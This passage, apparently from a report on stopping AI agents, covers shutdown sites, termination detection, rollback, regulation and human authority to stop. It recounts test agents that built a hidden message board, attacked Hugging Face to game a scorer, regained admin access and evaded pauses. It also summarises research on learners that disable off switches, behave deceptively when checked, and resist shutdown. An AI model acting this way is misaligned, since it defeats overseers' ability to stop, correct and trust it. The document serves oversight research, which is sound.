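| Compute hardware | The processors stop working for the model | Copies of the model on other processors | A chipmaker or regulator |
| Power | Every machine on the supply stops | Machines elsewhere, and whatever the agent has set going outside | A utility or data centre |

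An AI developer can stop serving a model to one company's account, or shut down the model's servers for every customer. Neither measure stops the company's agent program, which may have 50 refund requests waiting. Some agent programs also switch to another developer's model when the usual one doesn't respond.

Halting the hardware is still mostly a plan. As Perez points out, export controls govern who acquires chips but not what the chips do afterwards, and chipmakers would first have to build in a switch like Petrie's. Cutting the power works on any chip, but it can corrupt the logs the supervisor needs to find out which customers the agent has paid.

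Perez's list isn't meant to be complete. He also mentions the channel through which agents communicate, a site that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face revealed. The refund job suggests another site, the service where the harm happens. The payment provider can block refunds from the company's account no matter which program, server or model sends the request.

Feldgoise and colleagues similarly describe "intervention levels", which run from physical infrastructure up to software and communications. Each level has an "intervention owner", the party with the technical control to carry out a shutdown order. That party may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. Unlike Perez's six sites, the levels include the network, where an operator can block a single address or cut the connections between many.

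Perez examines what each way of halting a system misses, while Feldgoise and colleagues start from the type of incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer can cut off his access, or a network operator can block his address. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once and more coordination. Whoever orders the stop has to know where the incident is coming from, the least disruptive measure that will end it, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked.

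### When every agent is idle

Verification is difficult even when all the agents cooperate. Suppose the company divides the refund job between two agents. Agent A works out whom the company overcharged, and agent B makes the payments. A sends B a batch of 50 customers and has nothing more to do. The supervisor's control program then checks both agents, and each reports that it is idle. Both reports are true, but the batch is still in transit from A to B, and B starts making payments when it arrives a moment later.

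Computer scientists consider a distributed computation terminated when every process is idle and no message is in transit. An idle process restarts only when it receives a message, so once this condition is true, it stays true. But nobody can see the whole system at one instant, so the control program has to combine reports collected from different machines at different times.

One method is to count messages. Each agent keeps a running total of the messages it has sent and received. Here A has sent one and B has received none, so one message is still on its way and the job isn't over. But a single round of questions can mislead:

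1. The control program asks A, which is idle and has sent 0 messages and received 0.
2. B, which is still working, sends A a question about a customer.
3. A starts looking into it, sends B a partial answer and keeps working.
4. B reads the partial answer, finishes its own work and goes idle.
5. The control program asks B, which is idle and has sent 1 message and received 1.

The totals match at one message sent and one received, and both agents have answered that they are idle, but agent A is working. A second round of questions exposes the error because the totals are now two and two. The control program may declare the job finished only if every agent is idle, the total sent equals the total received, and a second round gives the same totals. Counters never go down, so unchanged totals mean that no agent sent or received a message between its two answers. Every agent was therefore idle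 and no message was in transit at the moment between the rounds. Friedemann Mattern described this four-counter method in 1987.

K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport's *Distributed Snapshots* (1985) takes a different approach and records the connections as well as the processes. It uses markers, special messages that separate what an agent sent before the snapshot from what it sent afterwards. In the case of the travelling batch, it works like this:

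1. B records that it is idle and sends A a marker.
2. A receives the marker, records that it is idle and that the connection from B is empty, and sends a marker back.
3. The batch is ahead of A's marker on the same connection, so it reaches B first. B adds it to the record as a message in transit.
4. A's marker reaches B, which completes the snapshot: two idle agents and one batch in transit.

The control program has now detected that work remains, and it can take another snapshot later. If a snapshot shows only idle agents and empty connections, the job was over by the time the snapshot was complete. This holds even though a snapshot may combine states that never existed at the same instant, because a system that has terminated stays that way.

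Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten's *Termination Detection for Diffusing Computations* (1980) gives a method for detecting when a job started by a single agent has finished. Every message requires an acknowledgement. An agent that receives a task while idle holds back its acknowledgement until it has finished and has received acknowledgements for everything it sent. Suppose a coordinating agent gives A a task and A passes part of it to B. A may finish its own part first, but it can't acknowledge the coordinator's message until B has acknowledged A's. When the coordinator is idle and has all its acknowledgements, nothing below it is still running. If B crashes before sending its acknowledgement, the coordinator waits forever. This is safer than wrongly reporting that everything has stopped, but the supervisor learns only that something is unfinished.

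In their basic form, all three methods assume that no messages are lost, that the list of processes and connections is complete, and that every process follows the rules and reports truthfully. Snapshots also need each connection to deliver messages in the order they were sent. An idle process must keep answering, too. If the supervisor kills A before the control program asks for its count, the record of the batch is lost, and B's count of zero makes the job look finished.

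The company can avoid that problem by making the agents exchange all their tasks through a message queue, a separate program that keeps its own count of them. These methods only detect that work has ended, so they can't stop two agents that endlessly give each other new tasks. The supervisor can do that by closing the queue. But neither the count nor closing the queue covers agents that have found another way to communicate.

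### Work that outlives its process

Killing an agent can move its work elsewhere. Many message queues keep each task until an agent confirms that it is done. If the supervisor kills an agent halfway through a refund, the queue waits a while and then gives the same refund to another agent. Server software that is set to keep ten copies of the agent program running will start ten more if the supervisor kills them all, so she has to change the number to zero first.

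Scheduled jobs run without the agent. If the agent has asked an email service to send 5,000 confirmations at nine the next morning, the service will send them whether or not the agent still exists. Such jobs also break the rule that an idle process wakes only when it receives a message, so a system can pass every termination test at midnight and start work again at nine.

Agents can also start other agents. If one agent starts three, each of those starts three, and each of those nine starts three more, 40 agents are running. Stopping the first may leave the other 39 running on different servers with their own credentials. The supervisor then has to search for them, unless agents could start others only through a program that records each new agent.

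A credential is a piece of text, separate from the process that uses it, and it works for anyone who has it until it expires or the service revokes it. An agent may have saved its credential in a file, passed it to another agent or used it to open a second account. Revoking the credential doesn't necessarily close that account, so the supervisor also needs a list of everything the agent used the credential to create.

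Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account, and then blocks the agent's credentials. The company says the shutdown holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That can be true only of credentials the product has on record, so an agent that has found somebody else's password on the internet could still use it.

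### Silence on the network

If a supervisor's control program sends a stop order to a server in another region and gets no reply, the supervisor cannot tell from that alone whether the agent has stopped. The order may have been lost, in which case the agent is still running. The agent may have stopped and its reply may have been lost. The server may have crashed an hour ago, or it may just be slow.

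Repeating the shutdown order doesn't help while the connection is down. As the wait for a reply grows, it becomes less likely that the server is merely slow, but the supervisor still can't tell whether the machine is dead or running behind a broken cable. An agent that has lost contact with the supervisor may also still be connected to the payment provider and sending a refund every two seconds.

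To find out whether an unresponsive agent has stopped, the supervisor needs evidence that doesn't travel over the broken connection. Someone can check the machine in person. Software that manages groups of servers often uses a technique called fencing: before giving an unresponsive server's work to another, it cuts the first server's power or access to shared storage, usually through a separate connection. The supervisor could do the same with a remote power switch on a separate network. Time-limited permission also helps if something outside the agent's machine enforces the limit, because the supervisor no longer needs to hear from the agent once its last permission has expired.

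The payment provider is again a good place to act. Once it confirms that it has revoked the credential, the supervisor knows that no new refund can go out under that credential, even though she doesn't know whether the agent is still running. This is a narrower guarantee than proof that the agent has stopped, but it covers what the customers care about.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Most of these problems came up in practice when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The two main accounts of the incident are the technical report that OpenAI published in August and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who come from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research and spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Their investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July, and they didn't check OpenAI's account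 of its own response, so the dates of that response come from OpenAI alone.

On 8 July OpenAI started a round of hacking tests that launched tens of thousands of agents. Each was supposed to work alone and without the internet, but about 1,200 shared an improvised message board, where they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which Wijk and colleagues think was mainly an attempt to learn how the tests' automatic scorer worked.

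OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June a security alert led responders to another round of the same tests, where they found the board, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 4 July heavy use by the agents crashed the internal service that hosted the board. The next day OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the end of the next day agents had a new board. The leaders of the response had not understood what the old board was for, so they had shut it down without stopping the agents that used it.

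Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring. *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that the company's staff closed the way in, removed the attacker's foothold, rebuilt the compromised machines and revoked the stolen credentials. They did this without knowing who was behind the attack or which model the agents were using. The day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected its data.

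At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, an alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity inside its research systems. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, over five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had gained administrator control of a research cluster. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. The two companies discovered that they were investigating the same agents only by comparing evidence, nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines and four days after Hugging Face announced the attack.

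Responders had to do more than end the test runs. In the first hours of 20 July, they also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories that the agents used as a message board. Before this cleanup, according to Wijk and colleagues, automatic tripwires had already sent information back to the board after the agent that set them had stopped running. The agents active on 19 July used a different model from the one that drove the attack on Hugging Face, and they regained administrator access with key material that earlier agents had left behind.

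OpenAI's list of its own running models was incomplete too. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything that used the family of models mainly responsible. On 29 July they found another version from the same family, which had little traffic, and shut it down. OpenAI had taken ten days from the alert to shut down the last known copy, on machines it controlled. The company is now building a tool to find and halt test runs across all its systems by type of agent, workload or task.

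It is less clear who stopped the attack itself. Hugging Face shut the agents out, but Wijk and colleagues found that activity had dropped sharply by the morning of 12 July. By then many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the coordinators the researchers identified, and the attack had produced little that helped the agents fool the scorer. In a notice published on a Thursday, Hugging Face said only that it had detected the attack "earlier this week", so its staff probably faced an attack already in decline. The incident therefore doesn't show that they could have stopped it at its height.

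It also provides little evidence of whether the agents would have resisted a human order, because nobody gave them one during the attack. OpenAI found many attempts to deceive the automatic scorer but little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. The agents did give one another orders, and the board had conventions such as HOLD and STOP, but these worked only some of the time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent complaining that others had "ignored our pause requests". A human stop order posted on the board might have worked no better.

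### One developer, several firms or nobody in charge

A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can give the strongest guarantee, because it can switch the model off for everyone and confirm from its own records that no more output is leaving. Anthropic did this in June 2026, and according to a news report that Perez cites, it had 90 minutes to take one of the models down. The guarantee depends on a complete list of where the model is running, including test versions, and on nobody having copied the weights. After the July incident, OpenAI moved the affected weights to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations, which makes it harder to restart them by mistake. Even so, the developer can promise only that the model has stopped, because it doesn't control its customers' agent programs, which may still be working through requests they have received.

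When a product spans several firms, each can guarantee only its own part. Suppose a stop requires five firms to act, and each does so within an hour 95 per cent of the time. If their delays are independent, all five act in time about 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵). Contracts can make a timely stop more likely by naming a contact at each firm, setting a time limit and requiring written confirmation.

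Without such agreements, shutdown depends on goodwill. Perez cites Conficker, a computer worm that began to spread in November 2008. Containing it required voluntary cooperation among antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage domain names. One participant said afterwards that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

It is usually better to design the product so that one firm can prevent the worst harm on its own. If every refund has to go through one account, the company can guarantee that no new refund will leave it once the payment provider confirms the block. This guarantee covers neither the emails nor refunds that the provider has already accepted. But the company can test it in advance, unlike a promise that everything will stop.

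Nobody can guarantee that a model will be shut down once its weights are public or stolen. The developer can delete the original files and ask hosting sites to remove theirs, but people who have already downloaded the weights can keep running them and make more copies. Suppose there are 1,000 copies and investigators have an independent 99 per cent chance of finding and deleting each one. They should expect to miss ten, and the chance that they get them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000.

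However, a copy does nothing until someone runs it. The largest models need expensive servers, so cloud providers can refuse to host them, though that doesn't stop a group with its own machines. Small models can run on a laptop. The remaining guarantees are local. A bank can close the accounts an agent uses, and a network operator can block its traffic. Hugging Face had to defend itself this way because it couldn't rule out that the attacker was using an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download.

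Models that no one controls centrally can also be useful in an emergency. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender studying malicious code from an attacker writing it. Hugging Face's staff instead used an open-weight model on their own machines. A switch that disabled every copy of every model would also disable the ones defenders rely on.

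### Can't we just unplug it?

The online essay *Can't we just unplug it?* lists six properties that make an AI system hard to unplug, contrary to the common argument that AI can't get out of hand because someone can always pull the plug. Officials at the British Foreign Office had raised the question with its author. A system may act too fast for people to react, gain power without their noticing, or have no single point of failure. People may depend on it too much to switch it off. It may also be able to defend itself, or spread by growing or copying itself. Enough of any one of these properties can make unplugging impractical.

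The July agents had some of these properties. They went from running code on one of Hugging Face's machines to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came almost eight days after the agents first ran that code. The agents also recovered quickly when OpenAI wiped their message board. The essay describes this kind of robustness as beyond the AI systems of its time, but it is no longer beyond current systems.

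In other ways, the agents were easy to shut down. Customers didn't depend on the internal research model, so OpenAI could stop it without disrupting its products. OpenAI's report doesn't mention any agent copying the model's weights, and the agents needed OpenAI's servers to keep working. Once the responders knew what to stop, they had the means to do it, which they would have lacked if the attacking agents had been running on stolen weights in several countries.

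Axios objects that strong AI systems run on many computers, so "There's no single plug to pull." That is true, but a developer that owns all the computers can switch off a thousand of them with one command if it has prepared for this, so the number of machines isn't its main obstacle. A more awkward question in the essay is who "we" are. OpenAI could have ended the attack at its source but didn't know that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face discovered the attack but had no control over the machines it came from.

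The same question arises when everyone knows how to shut a system down. The essay predicts that the earliest difficulties will come from dependence, because people who would lose something in a shutdown, including users who have come to see an AI system as a friend or partner, have a reason to oppose it. A developer that can switch off such a system in minutes may still face weeks of argument about whether to do so.

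## Systems that keep learning

A system that keeps learning is harder to stop reliably, partly because it may learn to avoid whatever leads to interruptions. Even a simple system that can't foresee a shutdown or plan around one can learn this by trial and error. The system may also change so much that earlier tests of its shutdown mechanism no longer apply.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The learner takes actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually shifts towards actions that have led to higher rewards. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation.

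### A robot that stays indoors

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which matters more to its owners. But it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing for the trip. If we ignore the walk to the door, an outdoor trip earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 on average. That is less than 0.6, so the robot learns to stay indoors and neglect its main job, even though its owners only meant to protect it from the rain.

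A learner that can reach its off switch may learn to disable it. In *Enter the Matrix* (2017), a simulated agent earns reward by standing on one square of a grid. When people use the switch during training, the agent eventually learns to walk to it, disable it and return to the square, a detour that hardly reduces its total reward.

Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to make an interruption look to the learning algorithm like the robot's own choice of action. Their interruption scheme has three parts:

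- *I* indicates whether to interrupt the robot, for example because an operator has sent a signal.
- π<sub>INT</sub> is the interruption policy, which the robot follows when interrupted. Here it goes back inside.
- θ is the probability that the robot responds to a signal.

If π is the robot's ordinary policy, it takes action *a* with probability

θ*I* · π<sub>INT</sub>(*a*) + (1 − θ*I*) · π(*a*).

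Whether this solves the problem depends on how the robot learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table of estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the value of taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, they move the estimate towards a target. If the action earned reward *r* and led to situation *s*′, the targets are:

- Q-learning: *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), using the best action available in *s*′.
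- Sarsa: *r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), using the action *a*′ that the robot actually takes next.

The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, but we can set it to 1 here and count only the rewards from the trip itself. Once the robot is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and going back empty-handed is worth 0. Suppose it makes ten trips and rain interrupts five. Sarsa's target for going outside is 1 on five trips and 0 on the other five, so its estimate settles around 0.5 and the robot stays in. Q-learning's target is 1 on all ten trips, because carrying a box is the best action outside whether or not the robot got to do it, so the robot keeps going out. The interrupted trips affect only its estimate for going back empty-handed, which is correctly 0.

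Sarsa needs one change to become safe. On a rainy trip, the modified version, Safe-Sarsa, ignores the action that the interruption forced on the robot. It instead draws *a*′ from the robot's ordinary policy, under which the robot would usually have carried a box.

### What the proofs require

Safe interruptibility is the property that interruptions do not teach a learning system to avoid or seek interruption. Formally, a policy π has it if, for any choice of *I* and π<sub>INT</sub>, there is some schedule on which θ rises to 1 and

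*V*\*(*h*) − *V*<sup>π</sup>(*h*) → 0

as learning continues. Here *h* is everything that has happened so far, including the interruptions. *V*<sup>π</sup> is the reward the policy can expect from then on if nobody interrupts it again, and *V*\* is the most that any policy could expect. So the learner ends up acting as well as possible for a world without interruptions, even though it learned in a world with them.

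Q-learning satisfies this definition. Sarsa fails even a weaker version that requires only the average gap to vanish. Orseau and Armstrong prove Sarsa's failure with a small example in which an agent can get a reward of 1 per step on a route where people interrupt it, or 0.9 on a route where they don't. With γ at 0.5, the first route is worth 2 without interruptions but at most 1.75 if the agent responds to at least half of them. The second is always worth 1.8, so an agent that counts the interruptions accepts a lower reward forever to avoid them.

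The proofs assume bounded rewards and a finite number of situations, each reachable from any other. The learner must also try every action in every situation infinitely often. This requirement conflicts with a reliable stop, because a robot that people always halt at a certain spot never finds out what it could do there. θ therefore has to stay below 1 during learning, so the robot sometimes ignores the button.

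The proofs allow, for example, the schedule θ = 1 − *c* / ln *t*, where *t* is the number of steps so far and *c* is at most 1. With *c* at 1, the robot still ignores 7 per cent of signals after a million steps and 5 per cent after a billion. A smaller *c* makes it more obedient but slows its exploration. Such schedules are slow enough to handle an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, so real operators could probably use schedules in which θ rises faster. Even so, an emergency stop has to be kept outside the scheme and work every time.

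Orseau and Armstrong also prove the weaker version for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, though the agent itself is too powerful for any computer to run. Great capability therefore doesn't by itself make a learner resist interruption. They leave open how to handle scheduled interruptions. If people switch a robot off at 2 a.m. every night, it should prepare by finishing its current job beforehand, but a safely interruptible robot acts as if it will never be interrupted.

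### When ignoring interruptions is a mistake

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to anything that makes an agent's action differ from the one its policy chose. In one test, an agent can disable an off switch on the way to its goal. Agents trained with Q-learning or a version of Sarsa like the safe one left the switch alone. Agents trained with standard Sarsa disabled it, as did those trained with evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and favour those with the highest total reward.

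In another test, the agent could get a small reward by drinking whisky, after which most of its actions became random. The agents that had left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and the others avoided it. An algorithm that ignores interruptions also ignores damage the agent does to itself, so designers have to decide which events the learner should ignore and record them differently from the rest.

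A third test shows how deceptive an agent can become when it maximises reward. The agent does a task either in a simulation or in reality, and both contain a loophole that earns extra reward. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation and aborts the real task if the policy uses the loophole. Q-learning agents tried to use the loophole in both settings, and the supervisor caught them. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies produced agents that avoided the loophole in the simulation and used it in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that the Q-learning agents are preferable despite their lower reward, because their failures show the supervisor that the reward is faulty.

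### Several learners at once

An agent can also learn from interruptions of other agents. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars earn reward for speed and lose a little for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes over to brake, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate. When it snows and Adam needs to slow down, he is afraid to brake, even though his brakes still work.

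Making each car safely interruptible on its own would not prevent this. El Mhamdi and colleagues show it with a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward if they match. Suppose the second agent prefers 1 and plays 0 only 10 per cent of the time. The first agent then earns a reward in 10 per cent of the rounds in which it plays 0. If people force the second agent to play 1 in nine rounds out of ten, that share falls to 1 per cent. Unless the first agent can observe the second one's actions, it learns that 0 has become a worse choice.

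If every agent observes what all the others do, Q-learning solves the problem, because each agent can link the reward to the whole combination of actions. But with many agents, there are too many combinations to learn. The alternative is to signal every agent when someone interrupts any of them, and to leave those steps out of the learning data. In the refund example, the agent that works out who is owed money would not learn from a step in which the supervisor interrupted the agent that pays.

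Leaving out data can introduce a bias of its own. If people interrupt only when the agent reaches a certain situation, and the training program deletes every such step, the agent learns that the situation never occurs. El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid this in their proof by assuming that an interruption depends on the situation and the actions, not on how the step turns out, but supervisors often intervene because something has just gone wrong. They also assume that agents store their estimates in tables, and leave neural networks for later work.

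### Language models trained on long tasks

Developers train language models to act as agents by having them attempt long tasks, such as fixing a bug, and rewarding success. They mostly use policy-gradient methods, which make the outputs from high-scoring attempts more likely and don't need a table of values. The proofs of safe interruptibility don't cover these methods, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether they can be made safely interruptible. When Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method, it behaved differently from every other algorithm in their study.

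RLOO, a descendant of REINFORCE, shows what might go wrong. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train models on coding and office tasks. The model attempts each task eight times, and the advantage of an attempt is its reward minus the average reward of the other seven. Training makes everything the model wrote in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

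Suppose a model is learning the refund job. Six attempts finish and earn 1, and a supervisor stops the other two. The effect depends on how the training program scores the stopped attempts:

| Treatment of the two stopped attempts | Advantage of a finished attempt | Advantage of a stopped attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Score them 0 | +0.29 | −0.86 |
| Score them 0.8 for good partial work | +0.06 | −0.17 |
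| Score them 0 for comparison, but don't train on them | +0.29 | Not used |
| Leave them out completely | 0 | Not used |

If stopped attempts score 0, training discourages everything the model wrote before the stop. That may include both the mistake that alarmed the supervisor and the model's honest report of it. An attempt that hid the same mistake would finish and be rewarded. In the third row, finished attempts still gain from the comparison, so training still moves the model towards behaviour that doesn't get stopped. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) uses this treatment for attempts that run out of time or space. Only the treatment in the last row removes the direct incentive to avoid being stopped.

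Developers already have to choose among these treatments, because training programs constantly cut attempts short. When an attempt exceeds its budget, Zhang and colleagues give it a score of 0 on office tasks and 80 per cent of the value of its work on coding tasks. They exclude attempts that end because a server failed, so that the model isn't penalised for the failure. Their rules don't mention stops by people. If a developer applied them unchanged, a supervisor's stop would have no effect on training if it looked like a server failure, but would lower the model's score if it looked like a timeout.

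Models adapt to these limits. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that when cut-off answers scored zero, early training reduced cut-offs while accuracy on complete answers fell. Scoring can also create the opposite incentive, to end early. According to *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a penalty for long attempts can make an attempt that ends after two turns score better than a real attempt that fails after a hundred. The program therefore gives certain early endings a score of −1. Without a rule like this, a model might learn to get itself stopped.

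Excluding stopped attempts from training has had mixed results. In *SWE-Master* (2026), excluding cut-off attempts made training collapse. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a run that stalled because so many attempts hit the length limit that excluding them discarded most of the data. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), however, the run without the exclusion collapsed, with its average reward rising from 0.34 to 0.57 and then falling to 0.08, while the run with it reached 0.91. These results all concern automatic limits. Stops by people are probably much rarer, so excluding them should lose little data. The bias that El Mhamdi and colleagues describe would remain, however. If supervisors stop attempts just as they go wrong, the model never trains on the worst mistakes. A developer could exclude the stopped attempt and separately train the model on examples of the mistake and the correct action.

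It isn't known whether training of this kind has already made models resist shutdown. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) found that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism even when told not to. *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down* (Live Science) reported that Palisade Research, which ran earlier shutdown tests, suspected that training on maths and coding problems rewards models for getting round obstacles. Testing this hypothesis would require training two copies of a model that differed only in how their training scored getting round obstacles.

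Developers could also design the reward so that a model gains nothing by running longer. *Towards shutdownable agents* applies Thornley's proposal in this way to two language models with about 8 billion weights each. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) uses "interruptible" in a different sense. It tests whether models still give good answers when someone cuts their reasoning short or changes the task midway, so its results provide little evidence about whether models learn to avoid interruptions.

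### What changes after release

Many deployed systems change between one stop and the next, though not always through their weights. Recommendation systems have updated their weights continuously for years. In 2022, ByteDance described one that learns from users' behaviour within minutes. The makers of the code editor Cursor said in 2025 that they retrain its autocompletion model on the suggestions users accept or reject, and release new versions several times a day. Most large language models, by contrast, appear to keep the same weights between releases. Agents built on them, such as OpenClaw, change mainly through their memory files.

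Stopping the agent program doesn't necessarily stop the learning. A separate training program may still be updating the weights from work the agent has already done. A stop therefore has to deal with each part that can change:

| Part | How it changes | What to do when stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A training program updates them | Halt updates, keep a copy for investigators, and go back to an earlier version if necessary |
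| Training data | Finished attempts wait in a queue | Hold the queue and remove attempts from the suspect period |
| Stored memory | The agent saves facts and instructions | Make it read-only, copy it, and remove suspect entries |
| Learned skills | The agent saves scripts or procedures for reuse | Disable new ones until someone has reviewed them |
| Retrieved notes | The agent, other agents or people edit shared documents | Record which versions the agent read, and correct them at the source |

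Operators should freeze every part of the system first, then save copies, and only then discard anything. If they start by deleting a suspicious memory, they may lose the only evidence of where it came from.

A company that stops an agent could easily overlook the training queue. *Arctic-SWE* accepts attempts from models up to eight versions old. Under the same rule, any of the agent's faulty attempts left in the queue could affect several later updates.

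### Checkpoints and rollback

A checkpoint of a learning system has to contain more than the weights. Zhang and colleagues' training program also saves the state of the optimiser (the part that calculates updates), the sampling plan, the random-number state, the queue of finished attempts and the list of pending tasks. When training resumes, finished attempts keep the version number of the model that produced them, and the program checks again whether they are recent enough to use. Pending tasks start over. This lets training resume consistently, but a checkpoint can bring back bad data along with good weights.

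Suppose the refund company retrains its model every night on the day's work, and the agent keeps a memory file. On Monday the company tests its stop mechanism. On Tuesday a fraudulent email leads the agent to save a note that refunds to a certain account need no checking. On Wednesday the agent sends 40 refunds to that account. The training program counts them as successes, so that night's update makes the model more likely to skip the check again. On Thursday the supervisor stops the agent.

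If she restores Monday's weights, the trained habit is gone, but the note is still in the memory file and the agent will follow it again; if she only deletes the note, the habit remains. Even if she does both, Wednesday's refunds may still be in the training queue, and training on them could bring the habit back. The agent may also have copied the note into the customer database or sent it to another agent, and no checkpoint of this agent covers those copies. Even a replacement model could pick them up, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 with key material left by agents running on another model.

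Rolling back also destroys useful changes. If a customer asked on Tuesday to receive no more emails, restoring Monday's memory erases the request. If the developer on Wednesday corrected a tendency to ignore stop orders, restoring Monday's weights brings the tendency back. To keep the good changes, the company needs a log of every change, with its time and source, so that it can restore the old state and reapply the changes it trusts. This is fairly easy for a memory file with separate entries but much harder for weights, because a single update combines what the system learned from many attempts. The developer usually has to retrain from the old checkpoint without the bad data.

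Some parts of a tested stop still work after the agent learns. Revoking its payment credential, for example, blocks refunds however its weights have changed, unless it has acquired another credential. But the agent may learn to start background jobs that the old stop doesn't shut down. Its monitor may miss new kinds of mistakes, and the model may stop obeying pause commands. The company therefore has to retest whatever depends on the agent's behaviour after every update.

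Nayebi gives a theoretical reason to tie such tests to a limited period. He proves that no general method can verify a hacked agent's behaviour over unlimited time. Over a fixed number of steps, verification is decidable, and auditors can do it efficiently under his conditions. By analogy, a company might certify one version of its agent for a limited time and let the certificate lapse when the agent changes. This would be least practical for systems that update several times a day.

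### European rules for machines that keep learning

Current law gives little guidance on what should happen to what a system has learned when it is stopped. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that none fully specifies what a stop must preserve.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027, covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which can change how they behave after leaving the factory. Before selling such a machine, the manufacturer must assess the hazards its intended evolution could create. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The manufacturer must also set limits for the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may change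 settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

The Regulation also requires data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems to be kept for a year, and a log of safety software versions to be kept for five years after each upload. If machine learning with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, an independent body must assess it before sale.

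These rules would cover Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse robot but not the refund agent, which isn't machinery. The robot would be allowed to learn a faster route across the yard, but not a new way of braking that made its emergency stop unsafe. The version log would help investigators find out when its safety software changed, although the Regulation doesn't explicitly require a way to roll back what the robot has learned. It also doesn't specifically address learning from interruptions. A robot that learned to stay indoors because people kept stopping it in the rain would remain within its permitted task and space, so it would probably comply.

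## Who may order a stop, on what evidence and how quickly

Someone has to decide to use the warehouse robot's emergency stop or revoke the refund agent's credential. Perez asks three questions about that decision, separate from the technical question of whether a stop is possible. The first is about authority: who has the power to order a particular stop, even if someone objects. The second is about the trigger, or what evidence justifies the order. The third is about standing, or whose knowledge counts in the decision, for example whether a bystander's counts or only a certified engineer's.

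Suppose a customer service clerk is the first to hear from people whose refunds never arrived. If the company acts only on alerts from its monitoring software, the clerk's report cannot lead to a stop. If nobody has settled how many complaints justify a stop, the complaints don't trigger one. If only the head of finance may revoke the credential and she is on a plane, nobody within reach has the authority to act. In all three cases, the wrong refunds continue even though the software that revokes the credential works.

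Similarly, OpenAI's on-call staff could have halted the tests in June 2026, but they didn't treat the agents' message board as grounds for a stop.

### Buttons that nobody pressed

The escalator that killed Steven McCluskey in February 2026 had a marked stop button that anyone could press, and the danger was plain to see. No rider pressed it. Indifference doesn't fully explain this, because two riders briefly pulled at him before moving on. The first call for help came after about twenty minutes, and a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21 a.m. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. This suggests that people need to have thought about the button before an emergency, though one rescue can't prove that the campaign worked.

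Professionals also fail to stop when a written rule requires it. Pilots must abandon a landing, climb and try again (a "go-around") if their approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high at a set point. They have the authority and expertise to do so. Yet only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches end in a go-around, according to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation report that Perez cites. Most of the rest presumably end in a safe landing, which teaches crews that the rule is overcautious. A supervisor whose AI agent usually recovers from odd behaviour could come to think the same about a rule for stopping it. The aviation industry has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

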